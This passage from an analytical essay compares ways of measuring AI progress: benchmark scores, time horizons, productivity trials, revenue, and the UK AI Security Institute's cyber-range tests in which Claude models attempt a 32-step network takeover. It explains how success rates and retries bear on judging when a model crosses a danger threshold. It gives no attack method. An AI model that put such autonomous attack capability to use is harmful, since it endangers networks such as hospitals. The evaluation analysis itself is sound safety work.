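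Naam draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. He sees no speed-up in progress so far and estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas in the central calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, less than a doubling would be enough. OpenAI's agents improved quickly in 2026 when measured at a 50% success rate, so progress seems to have stalled mostly because the threshold was set at 80%.

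These measures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's index can rise even if the success rate on a given task stays the same, because researchers can hand over more work and correct more failures. Anthropic's figures also include whatever tasks staff chose to give Claude, while Naam asks how long a task an agent can finish reliably. Someone who wants to know whether research is faster would learn more than from either number by looking at when the company reached comparable savings in compute, with an estimate of how much staff and experimental compute each one took. Some researchers have proposed that companies also track how staff divide their time and what share of the research budget goes to computing rather than wages.

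Code volume is a particularly poor substitute. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human review of code has become the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found the same problem among programmers in general.

### Crossing a danger threshold

A government worried about AI-run cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can carry out a complete attack. An ordinal scale can be enough for this, because whether the model passes that threshold matters more than the distances between scores.

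The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. Claude Mythos Preview then completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten.

The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to the danger. An average of 16 could mean that every attempt stopped at step 16 and the attack never succeeded, or that half the attempts failed immediately and half completed the attack. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 would mean that about one attempt in five succeeded.

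The share of completed attacks has a different weakness, which is that it gives little warning. Suppose the error rate per step halves across successive models, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. If steps are independent, the chance of completing all 32 rises from 0.4% to 7%, 27%, 52% and 72%. An institute that tested each model ten times would probably see no successes from the first and might see none from the second, then a sudden run of successes from the rest. Even a model that fails all ten tests could have a true success rate of up to 26%, allowing the usual 5% risk of error.

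Small samples also make it hard to compare models that do succeed. If two equally good versions completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, the later one would lead by three or more about one time in five through luck alone. The improvement from three successes to six is therefore plausible but not well established. If the observed success rates are accurate and steps are independent, the error rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%, and the length of attack that the model completes half the time rose from 18 steps to 43.

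Time horizons can help with the warning, because they keep rising while success on a long attack is still close to zero. The institute also estimates horizons for cyber tasks, and its May 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the newest models above the earlier trend. But a horizon can't replace the range, because a two-day attack made of routine steps may be easier for a model than a two-hour one that depends on a single unusual insight.

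Attackers can also tolerate a much lower success rate than most paid work allows. An accounting firm can't use a program that completes the books correctly in only three months out of ten. An attacker with the same 30% success rate who can make five independent attempts has an 83% chance of getting through at least once, and with a 60% success rate the chance is 99%. Real defenders may notice the first attempt and close the gap, so these figures are upper estimates for a watched network. Still, because an attacker can retry, a 50% or 80% horizon can make a threat seem further off than it is.

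A threshold for what a model can do still means the same thing when the scale changes, but a threshold for the pace of progress, such as a doubling, usually doesn't.

AI Futures Project defines an "Automated Coder" by a company's preference between two alternatives rather than by a capability score. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing how many ECI points separate the system from its predecessor, though an outsider may have trouble finding out what the company would choose.

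### Measuring capability in money

Some critics of capability scales consider money the least bad measure, because it is a ratio scale and people already care about it. The amount customers would pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would obviously matter, but a reader may not know whether to worry about an ECI of 300.

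But prices don't measure this worth directly, because competition holds them down. If a model saves a customer $1,000 a month and the next-best model saves $950, the better model's owner can charge only about $50 a month more than the rival charges, no matter how valuable both models are. When four companies are within 25 Elo points of each other, as in Stanford HAI's list, even a very capable model may earn only a modest margin.

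Revenue can also fall as AI does more work. If the price of a task falls to a tenth and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves. Conversely, revenue can be inflated when investors subsidise cheap access, or when AI companies and their suppliers finance each other's purchases. In early 2026, Todd noted that AI revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow to that of the field now that it had caught up with OpenAI. A company that is catching up can grow very fast without the technology as a whole advancing any faster. Todd suggests also watching the price of compute, since rapidly improving algorithms should make each chip more valuable and push up its rental price.

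Economic measures lag behind capability because firms have to learn about a model, build products around it and change how their staff work. A surge in spending on coding agents in 2026 may reflect models that were already good enough in 2025. Total employment and national output would respond even more slowly, and many other things affect them. A pension fund can tolerate this delay, but a government that wants to prevent an attack cannot. A model's ability to break into a hospital's network might generate no revenue before someone misuses it.

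AI Futures assumes that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about 17% per point. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, revenue would grow 8.6-fold annually. In the conversion fitted by Ho and colleagues, 15 points also multiply the time horizon by about ten, so the assumption implies that revenue rises in proportion to the horizon. They also estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 9 points, which would bring in about four times the revenue. These revenue figures all depend on a forecaster's assumption about how value relates to ability. The productivity trials and the figures for software releases give reasons to doubt that the relation will stay constant, since in both cases human bottlenecks limit gains that look much larger on benchmarks.

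Measuring research spending in dollars doesn't settle which scale to use for capability. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last. That conclusion depends on what counts as a unit. If the cost of an extra ECI point rose by 10% with each point, the cost of an extra hour of time horizon would fall, because each point adds about 17% more hours than the one before.

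### Matching the scale to the question

The table sets each scale beside the strategic question it answers best.

| Scale | Question it suits | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage on a fixed benchmark | Can the model do this particular set of tasks? | Flattens near the top even if progress continues |
| Elo rating | Who wins a repeated contest under fixed rules? | Leaves out budgets, defences and contests of other kinds |
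| Ability score, such as the ECI | Which model is ahead overall, and by how many months? | Equal gains in points need not be equal gains in usefulness |
| Time horizon | How long a job could AI take on if someone checks the result? | Ignores the human work around the job and the reliability it needs |
| Randomised productivity trial | How much time does AI save people now? | Loses the keenest users and the tasks where AI helps most |
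| Finished output, such as releases | How much of the gain reaches customers? | Misses changes in quality and software for internal use |
| Share of research that AI leads | How far have staff handed over the work? | Can jump while the pace of research hardly changes |
| Completion rate for a whole attack | Has the model crossed a danger threshold? | Stays near zero until shortly before the threshold |
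| Revenue and prices | What is the capability worth to buyers? | Responds late, and competition or subsidies distort it |
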